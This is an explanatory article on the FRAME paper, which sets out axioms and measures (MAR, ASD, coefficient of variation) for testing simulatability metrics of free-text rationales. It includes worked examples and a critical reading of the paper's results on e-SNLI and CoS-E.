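# FRAME: how Aaron Chan, Xiang Ren and colleagues tested metrics for free-text rationales

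## Free-text rationales and the metrics that score them

FRAME is a procedure for testing metrics that score free-text rationales, which are explanations, in ordinary sentences, of why a language model made a prediction. Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022) presented it in *Frame* because several such metrics existed, but nobody had a protocol for finding out whether they were reliable. FRAME checks whether a metric gives its highest scores to rationales that support the label by construction, whether it reacts to changes of meaning, and whether its scores stay stable when the explained model gets better or worse at its task. It does not rank explanations or the models that write them.

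The paper's example is a commonsense question about where a lantern is likely to be if it is not for sale. The model predicts "house". A rationale for that prediction might be "People keep the lanterns they own at home."

That sentence supplies a step the question doesn't state, from owning a lantern to keeping it at home. An older and more common kind of explanation, the extractive rationale, marks the words of the input that mattered most for the prediction, so it could mark "not for sale" but could not express that step. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, argue that extractive rationales necessarily fall short on tasks like this one, where the answer depends on knowledge of the world, and that free text can fill the gap.

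A model can generate any sentence as a free-text rationale, including one that is false or unrelated to how it arrived at the label. Researchers therefore separate two properties of a rationale. *Faithfulness* is how well it reflects the reasoning the model actually used, and *plausibility* is how well it agrees with human reasoning. Suppose the model predicted "house" only because "house" was a frequent correct answer in its training data. The sentence about people keeping lanterns at home would then be plausible but unfaithful. "House is usually the right answer" would be faithful, though few readers would accept it as a reason.

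For years researchers mostly scored generated rationales by their similarity to human ones, often with BLEU, a measure of overlapping phrases that comes from machine translation. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) argue against this with an example in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. Suppose the correct answer is A and the human explanation in the dataset supports A, but the model predicts B. A generated rationale for A will get a better BLEU score than one for B, even though only the rationale for B explains the model's output. Wiegreffe and colleagues add that one question can have many valid rationales, so similarity to a single human-written one is a poor measure of quality.

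### Simulatability

The alternative is to measure what a rationale does for someone trying to predict the model. Call the model under explanation the task model, and call the observer who tries to predict its output the simulator. The simulator can be a person or another model. A rationale is useful to the extent that the simulator predicts the task model's label more often with it than without it. In practice this takes two simulators: a control model *G*, which sees only the task input, and a treatment model *H*, which sees the input and the rationale. Simulatability is the treatment accuracy minus the control accuracy:

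$$\text{sim}(r) = \text{acc}_H(\hat{y} \mid x, r) - \text{acc}_G(\hat{y} \mid x)$$

Here *x* is the input, *r* the rationale and *ŷ* the label that the task model predicted, right or wrong.

In a hypothetical example, a task model has answered 1,000 questions. *G* predicts the task model's answer for 620 of them from the questions alone, and *H* predicts it for 790 when the rationales are added. Simulatability is 79% − 62%, or 17 percentage points.

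On a single question, the score is 1 if the rationale turned the simulator's wrong prediction into a right one, 0 if it changed nothing, and −1 if it turned a right prediction into a wrong one. Hase and colleagues give an example of a −1 from their data, a question about when people buy more products, with "economic boom" as the answer. The entire human-written explanation is "being able to use", which is one of the wrong options. Both the simulating model and the human simulators got the answer right from the question alone and got it wrong after seeing the explanation.

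Simulatability predates its use on free text, and in earlier work people usually did the simulating. Hase and colleagues were the first to apply it to natural-language explanations. They trained a model to stand in for the human observer and tested the substitution in two experiments with human subjects. Wiegreffe and colleagues report that the automated scores correlated moderately to highly with the human ones. Hase and colleagues' full metric also corrects for label leakage, which occurs when the label can be read directly from the rationale.

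The task model can't usefully serve as its own simulator, although that would be simpler and no other model resembles it more closely. Given the input alone, the task model always reproduces its own prediction, so control accuracy is 100%. Because treatment accuracy can't exceed 100%, the best possible score is zero, which a rationale can reach only by changing no prediction. The simulators therefore have to differ from the task model to leave room for a gain, and reading the score as evidence of faithfulness then requires two assumptions.

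One assumption is that agreement between rationale and label is evidence about the model's reasoning. Simulatability directly measures rationale-label consistency (RLC), which is how well the rationale supports the predicted label. A model could predict "house" for a bad reason and then produce an excellent argument for it, in which case consistency would be high but faithfulness low. Wiegreffe and colleagues treat an association between label and rationale as a necessary property of a faithful explanation, which leaves open whether it is sufficient. They point out that a large network trained both to label and to imitate human rationales might learn to do both well without using any shared information in its parameters.

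They looked for signs of such sharing with two tests. In *robustness equivalence*, they added noise to the model and compared how well labels and rationales withstood it, measuring rationale quality with a variant of simulatability. If both come from shared machinery, they should deteriorate together. *Feature importance agreement* uses gradients to find which input words most influenced the label and which most influenced the rationale, and compares the two sets. The models they studied did well on both tests, which is some evidence of sharing in those models on those tasks. A simulatability score alone provides no such evidence, because it depends only on the text of the rationale and the label.

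The other assumption is that the simulator reasons like the task model. If the simulator has much more information about lanterns than the task model, it may predict "house" without help, and a good rationale will then get no credit. The simulator may also give little weight to a rationale that matches the task model's reasoning exactly, because it reaches the answer differently. In either case the score reflects the simulator's knowledge as well as the rationale's quality. When the simulators are people, Chan and colleagues treat the same formula as a measure of plausibility, because it then measures whether the rationale works for a human reader.

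### The models and the data

The experiments in all three papers use T5, a language model from Google that treats every task as turning one text into another. T5 first learns general English from a large corpus (pretraining), and researchers then train it on a particular task (fine-tuning). The base version has 220 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards. Chan and colleagues used this version by default for the task model and both simulators.

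Because T5 outputs text, it can produce a label and a rationale in one sequence. Models that do this are called self-rationalizing. The main alternative was a pipeline, in which one model generates a rationale from the input and a second model predicts the label from that rationale. A pipeline looks faithful by design, since the label depends on the rationale. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that pipelines worked less well than self-rationalizing models on commonsense questions. The first model has to explain an answer before any answer has been predicted, and the second doesn't receive the question. FRAME therefore deals with self-rationalizing models.

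Three datasets supply the inputs, the correct ("gold") labels and human-written rationales.

e-SNLI contains pairs of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The task is to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral towards it, so there are always the same 3 labels. In one example the premise describes a laughing child in a swing with a dark-haired woman behind her, and the hypothesis has a young mother playing with her daughter. The label is "neutral", and the human rationale is "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother." The training set has 549,357 such pairs.

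CoS-E adds human explanations to CommonsenseQA, a dataset of multiple-choice commonsense questions. Each question has 3 answer choices in version 1.0 and 5 in version 1.11. The choices differ from question to question, so a model cannot rely on learning what a few fixed labels mean. The training sets are also far smaller, with 7,610 and 9,741 questions respectively.

The human rationales also differ in how well they can be understood without the input. Wiegreffe and colleagues trained a model to predict the correct answer from the human rationale alone, or from the rationale and the answer choices for CoS-E. The model was right 97.7% of the time on e-SNLI, 84.8% on CoS-E v1.0 and 68.6% on CoS-E v1.11. They attribute e-SNLI's high figure to its instructions, which told annotators to write self-contained explanations. Many CoS-E rationales make sense only next to their question.

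### Four ways to compute the score

The formula doesn't specify what the simulators are or how they learn. Chan and colleagues compared four versions of simulatability, which differ in whether the simulators are separate from the task model, whether they learn to predict gold labels or the task model's predicted labels, and whether they start from pretrained weights.

| Metric | Simulator | Learns to predict | Starts from |
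|---|---|---|---|
| F-GOLD | The task model itself | Gold labels | Pretrained weights |
| GH-GOLD | Separate *G* and *H* | Gold labels | Pretrained weights |
| GH-PRED | Separate *G* and *H* | The task model's labels | Pretrained weights |
| NP-GH-PRED | Separate *G* and *H* | The task model's labels | Random weights |

F-GOLD uses the task model, F, as both control and treatment, which the formula seemed to rule out. F is the control when it receives only the input, and the treatment when it receives the input with a rationale attached. Chan and colleagues introduced F-GOLD as a baseline. It doesn't require assuming that another model reasons in the same way as F, but its scores can never rise above zero.

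GH-GOLD trains separate simulators on the dataset's correct answers (the gold labels), following Wiegreffe and colleagues. Their noise experiments damaged the task model so badly that its outputs were often impossible to simulate, so they measured how well rationales helped to predict the gold labels instead. To check the automated metric, one of them scored 60 examples by hand and agreed with it on 82.5%.

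Training a simulator on gold labels causes a problem only where the task model is wrong, because elsewhere the model's predictions match the gold labels. A simulator that had learned the task perfectly would disagree with the task model on every example the task model got wrong, and the metric would count each disagreement as a failure to simulate. Wiegreffe and colleagues also scored their simulators against the gold labels, which creates the opposite problem, because a convincing rationale for a wrong prediction leads the simulator away from the gold label and lowers its score. This may partly explain why the rationales of their self-rationalizing models scored below zero on all three datasets, at −0.9 points on e-SNLI and about −6 on both versions of CoS-E. Another possible reason is that the treatment model was trained on human rationales but tested on machine-written ones.

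GH-PRED removes the mismatch by training *G* and *H* on the labels that the task model predicted, including its errors. As a result, the simulators are specific to that task model and must be retrained for any other. Hase and colleagues used a similar method, training a single T5 simulator on the task model's outputs. They randomly dropped either the input or the explanation from its training examples so that the same network could later serve as control or treatment.

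Chan and colleagues propose NP-GH-PRED, which is the same as GH-PRED except that its simulators are non-pretrained (NP) and start from random weights. They reason that a pretrained control model's prior knowledge hides what the rationale contributes.

In Wiegreffe and colleagues' experiments, a pretrained treatment model given human rationales reached 98.7% on e-SNLI, 7.8 points above the control. The control model must therefore have scored about 91% without rationales, so even perfect explanations could have added only 9 points. The same subtraction puts the control at about 62% on CoS-E v1.11, which leaves 38 points to gain. A raw score of 8 would thus be close to the maximum on e-SNLI but mediocre on CoS-E. A control model that could only guess among three options would score about 33%, leaving 67 points to gain.

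Starting the simulator from random weights creates that room but weakens the assumption that it reasons like the task model. The task model was a pretrained T5, and a network trained only on a few thousand multiple-choice questions is a strange substitute for it. Whatever such a network gains from a rationale probably comes from surface patterns that link the rationale's words to the label. That may be acceptable for measuring consistency between the rationale and the label, but it is harder to accept as evidence of how the task model reasons.

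### Authors and versions

Aaron Chan, of the University of Southern California, led the work as a student researcher at Meta AI. Xiang Ren, the last author, was also at the university. The other five authors, Shaoliang Nie, Liang Tan, Xiaochang Peng, Hamed Firooz and Maziar Sanjabi, were at Meta AI.

The paper has two versions, which differ in how they describe what the metrics measure. The first, from July 2022, called them "simulatability metrics" and presented its main experiments as an evaluation of faithfulness, though it warned that simulatability covers only one aspect of faithfulness. The second, from late 2022, used the term "rationale-label consistency" instead, which describes what the formula measures more modestly and accurately. It also dropped an analysis of label leakage and added a conclusion on the limits of using consistency to judge rationales.

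Under its new title, the paper appeared at BlackboxNLP 2022, a workshop on analysing and interpreting neural networks for language. The workshop was held in Abu Dhabi and online on 8 December as part of EMNLP 2022, a major conference on language processing. Its programme lists FRAME in both virtual poster sessions, but the proceedings' table of contents omits it, which suggests that it was one of the workshop's 13 extended abstracts. The preprint is still the place to read the full paper.

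## How to run the three tests

FRAME consists of three requirements for a good metric, which Chan and colleagues call axioms, and a way of measuring how well a metric meets each one. All three tests need a trained task model, its predictions and the metric's simulators. For a metric with separate simulators, the preparation goes as follows:

1. Fine-tune a self-rationalizing task model. For the lantern question, the training target is the label "house" followed by the dataset's rationale, "a house is the only place that is not likely to sell things".
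2. Run the task model on the test questions and keep every predicted label, right or wrong, together with its rationale.
3. Train the control model *G* and the treatment model *H* on gold labels or on the task model's own labels, depending on the metric.
4. Measure the accuracy of *G*, and the accuracy of *H* with each kind of rationale in the tests.

F-GOLD skips step 3 because the task model fills both roles. For CoS-E, the questions have to come from the validation set (950 in v1.0 and 1,221 in v1.11), because the test of Axiom 1 needs human rationales and Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that the test set has none.

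The same example, with invented numbers, illustrates all three tests. A task model answers 1,000 questions with three choices each and gets 800 right. *G* predicts 450 of the task model's answers, so control accuracy is 45%. *H*'s accuracy depends on the rationale it receives.

| Rationale | Accuracy of *H* (invented) | Simulatability |
|---|---|---|
| The task model's predicted label | 90% | 45 |
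| The task model's own rationale | 72% | 27 |
| The human rationale | 60% | 15 |
| The gold label | 75% | 30 |
| The predicted label, reworded | 88% | 43 |
| A different label | 20% | −25 |

### Axiom 1: the predicted label should score highest

Nobody knows what score an ordinary rationale deserves, because free text can take any form and the model's reasoning is too complex for anyone to work out the score in advance. If a metric gives 30 points to "People keep the lanterns they own at home", there is no correct score to compare that with.

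Chan and colleagues get around this by using a rationale whose place on the scale they do know. Nothing supports the label "house" more strongly than the word "house", so they use the predicted label as its own rationale and call it the reference rationale. A metric of rationale-label consistency should score it above any rationale *r* that differs from it in meaning:

$$\text{sim}(\hat{y}) > \text{sim}(r)$$

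"House" is useless as an explanation, and researchers disagree about whether a metric should reward it. This test uses it as a known reference for checking the metric. The reference rationale is always the label that the task model predicted, so if the model wrongly chose "dark place", the reference rationale is "dark place".

The test compares the reference rationale with three others: the task model's own rationale (*r̂*), the human rationale (*ṙ*) and the gold label (*ẏ*). For each one, the tester divides the accuracy of *H* with the reference rationale by its accuracy with the other rationale. The average of the three ratios is the Mean Accuracy Ratio (MAR), which the first version of the paper called the Mean Oracle Rationale Accuracy Ratio:

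$$\text{MAR} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{r \in \{\hat{r},\, \dot{r},\, \dot{y}\}} \frac{\text{acc}_H(\hat{y} \mid x, \hat{y})}{\text{acc}_H(\hat{y} \mid x, r)}$$

In the invented example, the ratios are 90/72 = 1.25, 90/60 = 1.50 and 90/75 = 1.20, so the MAR is 1.32. Chan and colleagues report the MAR alongside the reference rationale's score, which is 45 here. Higher is better for both.

Dividing one simulatability score by another would give erratic results, because the scores can be zero or negative. Suppose *H* had reached 46% accuracy with the human rationales, one point above the control. Their score would be 1, and the ratio of the reference rationale's score to theirs would be 45. At 44%, their score would be −1 and the ratio −45. The ratio of accuracies would change only from 1.96 to 2.05. Control accuracy is the same for every rationale, so leaving it out doesn't affect their order.

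A metric passes if all three ratios are above 1. The average can hide a failure. For example, ratios of 0.90, 1.50 and 1.50 give a MAR of 1.30, even though one of the ordinary rationales scored higher than the reference.

The size of the MAR is harder to interpret, partly because the gold and predicted labels are the same whenever the task model is right. In the example, they differ on 200 questions. A treatment model that repeated any label it received would reach 100% with the predicted label and 80% with the gold label, a ratio of 1.25. If the task model had got 950 questions right, that ratio would be 1.05. Two metrics' MARs are therefore comparable only if they come from the same task model and the same questions.

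### Axiom 2: only a change of meaning should change the score

Simulators are statistical models that may respond to the wording of a rationale more than to its meaning. Axiom 2 therefore alters the reference rationale in two ways. An *equivalent* perturbation changes the wording but keeps the meaning, and should barely affect the score. A *contrastive* perturbation changes the meaning, and should affect the score a lot. Chan and colleagues perturb only the reference rationale because they know it strongly supports the label, whereas an ordinary rationale might have little support to lose.

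For e-SNLI, the equivalent perturbation replaces the label with a sentence. "Contradiction" might become "The hypothesis conflicts with the premise." Because there are only three labels, a person can write several paraphrases of each in advance, and the tester then picks one at random for each example.

This doesn't work for CoS-E, because every question has its own answer choices and nobody could write paraphrases for all of them. Chan and colleagues instead wrote a set of general affirming sentences and put a randomly chosen one in front of the answer. "House" might become "The following rationale is faithful: house".

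For every dataset, the tester makes the contrastive perturbation by replacing the predicted label with another possible label, chosen at random. In the lantern question, the alternatives to "house" are "antique shop" and "dark place".

The measure for both perturbations is the Absolute Simulatability Difference (ASD):

$$\text{ASD}(a, b) = \lvert \text{sim}(a) - \text{sim}(b) \rvert$$

Here *a* is the reference rationale and *b* is the perturbed one. In the example, rewording lowers the score from 45 to 43, an ASD of 2. A different label lowers it from 45 to −25, an ASD of 70. This metric would do well on both parts of the test. Control accuracy cancels out in the subtraction, so the ASD depends only on *H*.

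Because the test takes the absolute value of the change in score, a metric whose score rose by 30 points when the rationale named the wrong label would get as much credit as one whose score fell by 30. Anyone running the test should therefore check the direction of the change too.

The equivalent test is also much easier on CoS-E than on e-SNLI. In e-SNLI, "The hypothesis conflicts with the premise" doesn't contain the word "contradiction", so *H* has to connect the two. The CoS-E version leaves the answer intact at the end of the sentence, so a simulator can pass by copying it. A low ASD on CoS-E is evidence that an irrelevant opening doesn't disturb the metric, but weak evidence that the metric can handle a real paraphrase.

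### Axiom 3: the task model's skill should not matter

The rationale "dark place" supports the prediction "dark place" as fully as the rationale "house" supports the prediction "house", whichever answer is correct. So a metric should give the reference rationale about the same score whether the task model is good or bad. If a metric fails this test, someone who uses it to compare two models' rationales can't tell whether a higher score comes from better rationales or from better answers.

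This test also uses only the reference rationale. A task model trained on less data may write worse rationales, and a good metric should then give them lower scores.

Chan and colleagues change the task model in three ways and compute the reference rationale's score for each version. The scores below are from the invented example.

| What changes in the task model | Settings | Scores (invented) | Coefficient of variation |
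|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the training data used | 100%, 50%, 30%, 10% | 45, 44, 41, 38 | 0.07 |
| Share of training examples with noisy labels | 0%, 10%, 30%, 50% | 45, 45, 43, 43 | 0.02 |
| Size | T5-Small, T5-Base, T5-Large | 48, 45, 42 | 0.05 |

The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean, and lower is better:

$$\text{CV} = \frac{\text{standard deviation of sim}(\hat{y})}{\text{mean of sim}(\hat{y})}$$

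In the first row, the mean is 42 and the standard deviation is 2.74, so the standard deviation divided by the mean is 0.07. Dividing by the mean makes different metrics comparable, because a standard deviation of 3 points is small for a metric with typical scores around 50 but large for one with typical scores around 5.

Dividing by the mean inflates the coefficient when the mean is close to zero. If every score in the first row were 40 points lower, the scores would be 5, 4, 1 and −2. Their spread would be the same, but the coefficient would rise from 0.07 to 1.37. For F-GOLD, whose scores can't rise above zero, the formula gives a negative result. Chan and colleagues list positive values for it, so they presumably ignored the sign of the mean.

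The last part of the test needs no new task model. The tester divides the questions into those the task model answered correctly and those it got wrong, computes the reference rationale's score for each group, and takes the ASD between the two. In the example the figures are:

| Questions | Accuracy of *H* (invented) | Accuracy of *G* (invented) | Simulatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 answered correctly | 91% | 48% | 43 |
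| 200 answered wrongly | 86% | 33% | 53 |

The ASD is 10. *H* did slightly worse on the wrong answers, but the score was higher because *G* did much worse. Control accuracy doesn't cancel here because the two groups contain different questions. Rationales for wrong answers would get 10 extra points that have nothing to do with the rationales.

Small differences in this test may be due to chance. Wiegreffe and colleagues' self-rationalizing model answered 64.84% of the 950 validation questions in CoS-E v1.0 correctly, leaving about 334 wrong answers. An accuracy near 50% on 334 questions has a standard error of about 2.7 points, and the other group adds more uncertainty to the comparison.

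### Choices left to the user

The most important choice is which rationales *H* learns from. Chan and colleagues say *H* receives one of four kinds in training: ordinary rationales, human rationales, gold labels or predicted labels. They don't say whether they trained a separate treatment model for each kind, or what they did for the perturbed rationales. In earlier work, Wiegreffe and colleagues trained on human rationales, and Hase and colleagues trained on the explanations that came with the task model's outputs.

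The choice can change the result of the contrastive test considerably. A treatment model that has learned from correct labels will tend to follow a wrong one, so its accuracy drops sharply. If the tester retrains *H* on wrong labels, *H* can learn that the label in the rationale is never the answer. With three possible answers, guessing between the other two gives 50% accuracy. In the invented example, the score would then be at least 5 instead of −25, and the ASD would be at most 40 instead of 70, for the same rationales.

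Chan and colleagues probably retrained *H* for GH-PRED. On e-SNLI, the reference rationale scored 9.10 points on this metric, and a wrong label changed the score by only 5.23, so it stayed above zero. Without retraining, wrong labels would probably have pushed it far below zero.

For Axiom 2, a single fixed treatment model seems better, because the test is meant to show what happens when a rationale's meaning changes, and a retrained model learns to use a misleading rationale as a clue. The choice is less clear for Axiom 1. A treatment model trained only on full sentences has never received a one-word rationale, so a low score for "house" might only reflect the unfamiliar format. Separate treatment models avoid that problem, but their scores measure how much a simulator can learn from each kind of rationale rather than how well one simulator can use them all.

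Chan and colleagues also don't specify how many paraphrases they wrote or how they made the noisy labels. The obvious way to make a noisy label is to replace the original with another one at random. The task model also learns from rationales, and the human rationale for that example still supports the original answer, so the tester has to decide whether to keep the rationale.

When the task model trains on only 10% of the data, the simulators could train on the same 10%, or on all the training questions with the task model's predictions as labels. Using the same 10% weakens the simulators too, so a change in the score could come from them or from the task model.

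The MAR, the ASD and the coefficient of variation have no pass mark. Chan and colleagues compare metrics with one another, combining the measures for each axiom into a single number, Normalized Relative Gain. A tester with only one metric can check whether the reference rationale comes first, but has to judge the other results without a threshold.

The full procedure takes a lot of computing. The 11 settings in Axiom 3 need nine different task models for each dataset, because some settings share the unmodified one. Chan and colleagues repeated their experiments with three random seeds, which brings the number of task models to 27. GH-PRED and NP-GH-PRED need a new *G* and *H* for each, so the total is at least 81 training runs. Wiegreffe and colleagues report that most of their T5-Base models took around 30 hours to train on e-SNLI with one graphics card, and less than an hour on CoS-E. At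 that rate, 81 runs on e-SNLI would take about 100 days on a single card, though the runs with less data would be faster. GH-GOLD can take much less computing. If its treatment model learns from human rationales, its training doesn't depend on the task model, so the same simulators can be used for all nine.

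## What the tests found, and why the proposed metric won

NP-GH-PRED, the metric proposed in the FRAME paper, did best on Axioms 1 and 3, and GH-GOLD did best on Axiom 2. The table shows each metric's Normalized Relative Gain, which combines its results on an axiom into one number, with 1 as the best possible value. Each cell lists the figures for e-SNLI, CoS-E v1.0 and CoS-E v1.11, in that order.

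| Metric | Axiom 1 | Axiom 2 | Axiom 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-GOLD | 0.50, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.10, 0.09, 0.04 | 0.27, 0.71, 0.57 |
| GH-GOLD | 0.04, 0.65, 0.70 | 0.74, 0.94, 0.93 | 0.26, 0.15, 0.00 |
| GH-PRED | 0.13, 0.66, 0.71 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.69, 0.30, 0.70 |
| NP-GH-PRED | 0.66, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 0.52, 0.36 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |

Chan and colleagues compare NP-GH-PRED with the strongest of the other three metrics on each dataset. They report an average lead of 41.7% on Axiom 1 and 42.9% on Axiom 3. On Axiom 2, NP-GH-PRED came first on e-SNLI, a distant second on CoS-E v1.0 and third of four on CoS-E v1.11.

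### What a 41.7% lead means

Normalized Relative Gain comes from *UNIREX* (2021), an earlier paper on extractive rationales by Chan and some of the same co-authors. For each measure, the worst metric in the comparison gets 0 and the best gets 1. The others fall in between, in proportion to their results:

$$\text{NRG}(z) = \frac{z - \text{worst}}{\text{best} - \text{worst}}$$

Here *z* is one metric's result. The combined number for an axiom is the average over that axiom's measures. Axiom 1 has two, the reference rationale's score and the Mean Accuracy Ratio (MAR, or MOAR in the paper's first version). On e-SNLI the calculation goes like this:

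| Metric | Reference score | Rescaled | MAR | Rescaled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-GOLD | −7.27 | 0.00 | 1.45 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| GH-GOLD | −1.70 | 0.09 | 1.01 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| GH-PRED | 9.10 | 0.26 | 1.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| NP-GH-PRED | 54.77 | 1.00 | 1.15 | 0.32 | 0.66 |

F-GOLD comes second here, although it gave the reference rationale the lowest score of the four. NP-GH-PRED's 0.66 is 32% higher than F-GOLD's 0.50. The same comparison gives leads of about 52% and 41% on the two versions of CoS-E, and the three leads average the reported 41.7%, apart from rounding.

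The percentage therefore doesn't mean that NP-GH-PRED is 41.7% more accurate. It also depends on which other metrics are compared, because the best and worst results set the scale.

The main table's figure of 1.01 for GH-PRED's average accuracy ratio on e-SNLI looks like a mistake. The appendix to the first version of the paper lists the three ratios as 1.01, 1.13 and 1.10, which average 1.08. Correcting the figure would raise GH-PRED's combined number from 0.13 to 0.21 and leave the ranking unchanged.

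With the corrected figure, removing F-GOLD from the e-SNLI comparison would give NP-GH-PRED a score of 1.00 and GH-PRED 0.35. NP-GH-PRED's lead over the best remaining metric would rise from 32% to nearly 190% without any change in either metric's raw results, so the raw scores are a better guide.

### The results behind the ranking

Apart from F-GOLD's, the raw scores for the reference rationale are much closer together on CoS-E than on e-SNLI:

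| Metric | CoS-E v1.0: score | CoS-E v1.0: MAR | CoS-E v1.11: score | CoS-E v1.11: MAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-GOLD | −34.39 | 0.85 | −35.63 | 0.83 |
| GH-GOLD | 17.93 | 1.33 | 21.16 | 1.47 |
| GH-PRED | 18.60 | 1.33 | 22.17 | 1.46 |
| NP-GH-PRED | 23.83 | 2.04 | 23.48 | 2.26 |

F-GOLD fails Axiom 1 on CoS-E. When the task model received its own answer as a rationale, it changed that answer on about 35% of the questions, and the reference rationale scored lower than all three ordinary ones. This is unsurprising because the task model had learned to write rationales but not to read them. GH-GOLD fails the axiom on e-SNLI, where the task model's own rationales scored higher than the reference (a ratio of 0.91).

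GH-PRED passes because all three of its ratios are above 1 on every dataset, though the lowest, on e-SNLI, is only 1.01. On average it ranks the reference rationale first, as the axiom requires, but NP-GH-PRED does so by a larger margin.

For Axiom 2, the measure is the change in score when the reference rationale is reworded or replaced with a wrong label:

| Metric | Reworded (lower is better) | Wrong label (higher is better) |
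|---|---|---|
| F-GOLD | 11.80, 5.61, 4.04 | 12.50, 26.91, 26.13 |
| GH-GOLD | 6.10, 0.67, 0.96 | 40.53, 83.09, 84.14 |
| GH-PRED | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 5.23, 15.09, 21.57 |
| NP-GH-PRED | 0.07, 0.74, 1.42 | 40.83, 26.21, 25.55 |

GH-GOLD won because the wrong labels on CoS-E lowered its scores by more than 80 points. A drop that large means that its treatment model usually followed the wrong label. Training may have prevented this in the other two metrics with separate simulators, GH-PRED and NP-GH-PRED. The appendix to the paper's first version calls GH-GOLD "Vanilla", GH-PRED "Pretrain+Retrain" and NP-GH-PRED "Retrain". If "Retrain" means that their treatment models trained on the wrong labels and learned to use them as clues, GH-GOLD's advantage comes from the training procedure, not the gold labels.

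The combined score is also misleading here. On CoS-E v1.11, NP-GH-PRED was more sensitive to wrong labels than GH-PRED, yet its combined score was lower (0.36 against 0.50). GH-PRED got the maximum of 1 for rewording and 0 for wrong labels, where it was the least sensitive of the four metrics. A metric that didn't use the rationales at all would also get 0.50, because neither kind of change would affect its scores.

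NP-GH-PRED's results were most consistent on Axiom 3, where it had the lowest variation on all 12 measures, with one tie. On e-SNLI, its coefficients of variation were 0.02 when the amount of training data changed, 0.03 for noisy labels and 0.04 for model size. GH-PRED's were 0.11, 0.21 and 0.16.

Those coefficients divide the spread by the mean, and NP-GH-PRED's mean on e-SNLI is about six times GH-PRED's. Multiplying each coefficient by the metric's score for the standard task model gives a rough spread in points. On e-SNLI, the spread is 1.0 to 1.9 points for GH-PRED and 1.1 to 2.2 for NP-GH-PRED, so the two were about equally stable. On CoS-E, where their means are similar, it reaches 7 points for GH-PRED and 2.4 for NP-GH-PRED. NP-GH-PRED was therefore more stable on CoS-E, but much of its apparent advantage on e-SNLI comes from dividing by a larger mean.

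### The user study

Chan and colleagues also ran a small study with people as simulators to test whether the Axiom 1 result would hold for plausibility. Five annotators predicted the task model's answers to 50 questions from CoS-E v1.0. For GH-GOLD, they read the questions and rationales in plain English, since people already have general knowledge and can do the task.

Annotators can't set aside their knowledge of English, so for NP-GH-PRED Chan and colleagues simulated a reader without prior knowledge by encrypting all the text. They used a Caesar cipher that moves every letter one place along the alphabet, which turns "hello" into "ifmmp". The annotators then had to learn from a few examples how the encrypted text related to the task model's answers.

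| | Plain text (GH-GOLD) | Encrypted text (NP-GH-PRED) |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the reference rationale | 51.6 (± 28.0) | 71.6 (± 7.65) |
| MAR | 2.03 (± 0.53) | 3.18 (± 0.60) |
| Confidence with the question alone (1 to 4) | 2.94 | 1.13 |
| Confidence with the human rationale | 3.47 | 1.76 |
| Confidence with the reference rationale | 3.41 | 3.44 |

The average improvement across the first two rows is 47.7%. If the ± figures are the spread among the five annotators, and the two conditions are independent, the 20-point difference in the first row has a standard error of about 13 points, so chance could easily produce it.

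The sample is small even for this field. According to *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation methods for generated text, the median human evaluation uses 100 texts, and most studies are too small to detect small differences between models. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) notes that when a small comparison finds a significant improvement, the result will probably exaggerate the true effect or even get its direction wrong.

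A larger sample wouldn't fix the design. In the lantern question, an annotator would see "ipvtf" both among the encrypted choices and as the rationale. The annotator could match the two without understanding either, and could only guess without the rationale. The study does show that people can use a repeated label when they can't read anything else. But plausibility means that a rationale makes sense to a human reader, and the cipher makes the rationale unreadable.

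### How much room the control model leaves

Chan and colleagues attribute their results to pretraining obscuring the signal. GH-PRED and NP-GH-PRED differ only in pretraining, so comparing them tests whether pretraining matters, and it clearly does. The figures also suggest a more specific explanation, which the paper doesn't give.

A simulatability score can't exceed 100 minus the control accuracy, and the e-SNLI results for the reference rationale fit this limit closely:

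| Questions | GH-PRED | NP-GH-PRED |
|---|---|---|
| Task model was right | 4.05 | 54.74 |
| Task model was wrong | 37.03 | 54.88 |

GH-PRED's treatment model probably predicted nearly every answer in both rows. Rewording the reference rationale changed GH-PRED's score by exactly 0.00 on all three datasets, as would happen if the treatment model's accuracy were 100% before and after. In that case, the control model predicted about 96% of the task model's right answers and 63% of its wrong ones. This is plausible because a pretrained model often gets the correct answer on its own but has more trouble predicting another model's mistakes.

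The rationale was equally good in both rows, and the treatment model used it equally well. GH-PRED's scores differ by 33 points because its control model left more room for improvement in one row than the other. NP-GH-PRED's control model, which had no prior knowledge, left about 55 points of room for improvement in both.

On this account, pretraining changes the scale of the score by different amounts for different questions. Axiom 3 is meant to catch this defect, but it doesn't mean that pretrained simulators are worse at judging what a rationale contributes.

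NP-GH-PRED's control model was also surprisingly weak. The metric's reference score of 54.77 on e-SNLI means the control model was at most about 45% accurate. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) reports that a simple text classifier reached 67.0% accuracy on SNLI, the dataset behind e-SNLI, from only the second sentence of each pair. That classifier predicted gold labels, while the control model predicted the task model's labels, but the two agree on most pairs.

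A network that starts from random weights and trains on half a million examples should be able to do at least as well as that classifier. If it had, the reference rationale could have scored no more than about 33. NP-GH-PRED's score would have fallen because its control model had improved. It would probably still have beaten GH-PRED's 9.10, but by a much smaller margin.

### Whether the simulator can read the rationales

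Removing pretraining also affects the treatment model, which has to read the rationale. CoS-E v1.0 has only 7,610 training questions, very few for learning English from scratch. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced T5, found that pretraining improved results most on tasks with little data.

The accuracy ratios in the first version's appendix show what this may have cost. A high ratio means that the treatment model did much better with the reference rationale than with the one compared. On CoS-E v1.0 they were:

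| Rationale compared with the reference | GH-PRED | NP-GH-PRED |
|---|---|---|
| The task model's own rationale | 1.10 | 1.75 |
| The human rationale | 1.43 | 2.85 |
| The gold label | 1.45 | 1.52 |

Because accuracy with the reference rationale can't exceed 100%, NP-GH-PRED's accuracy with human rationales was at most 100/2.85, or about 35%. Guessing among three choices would give 33%.

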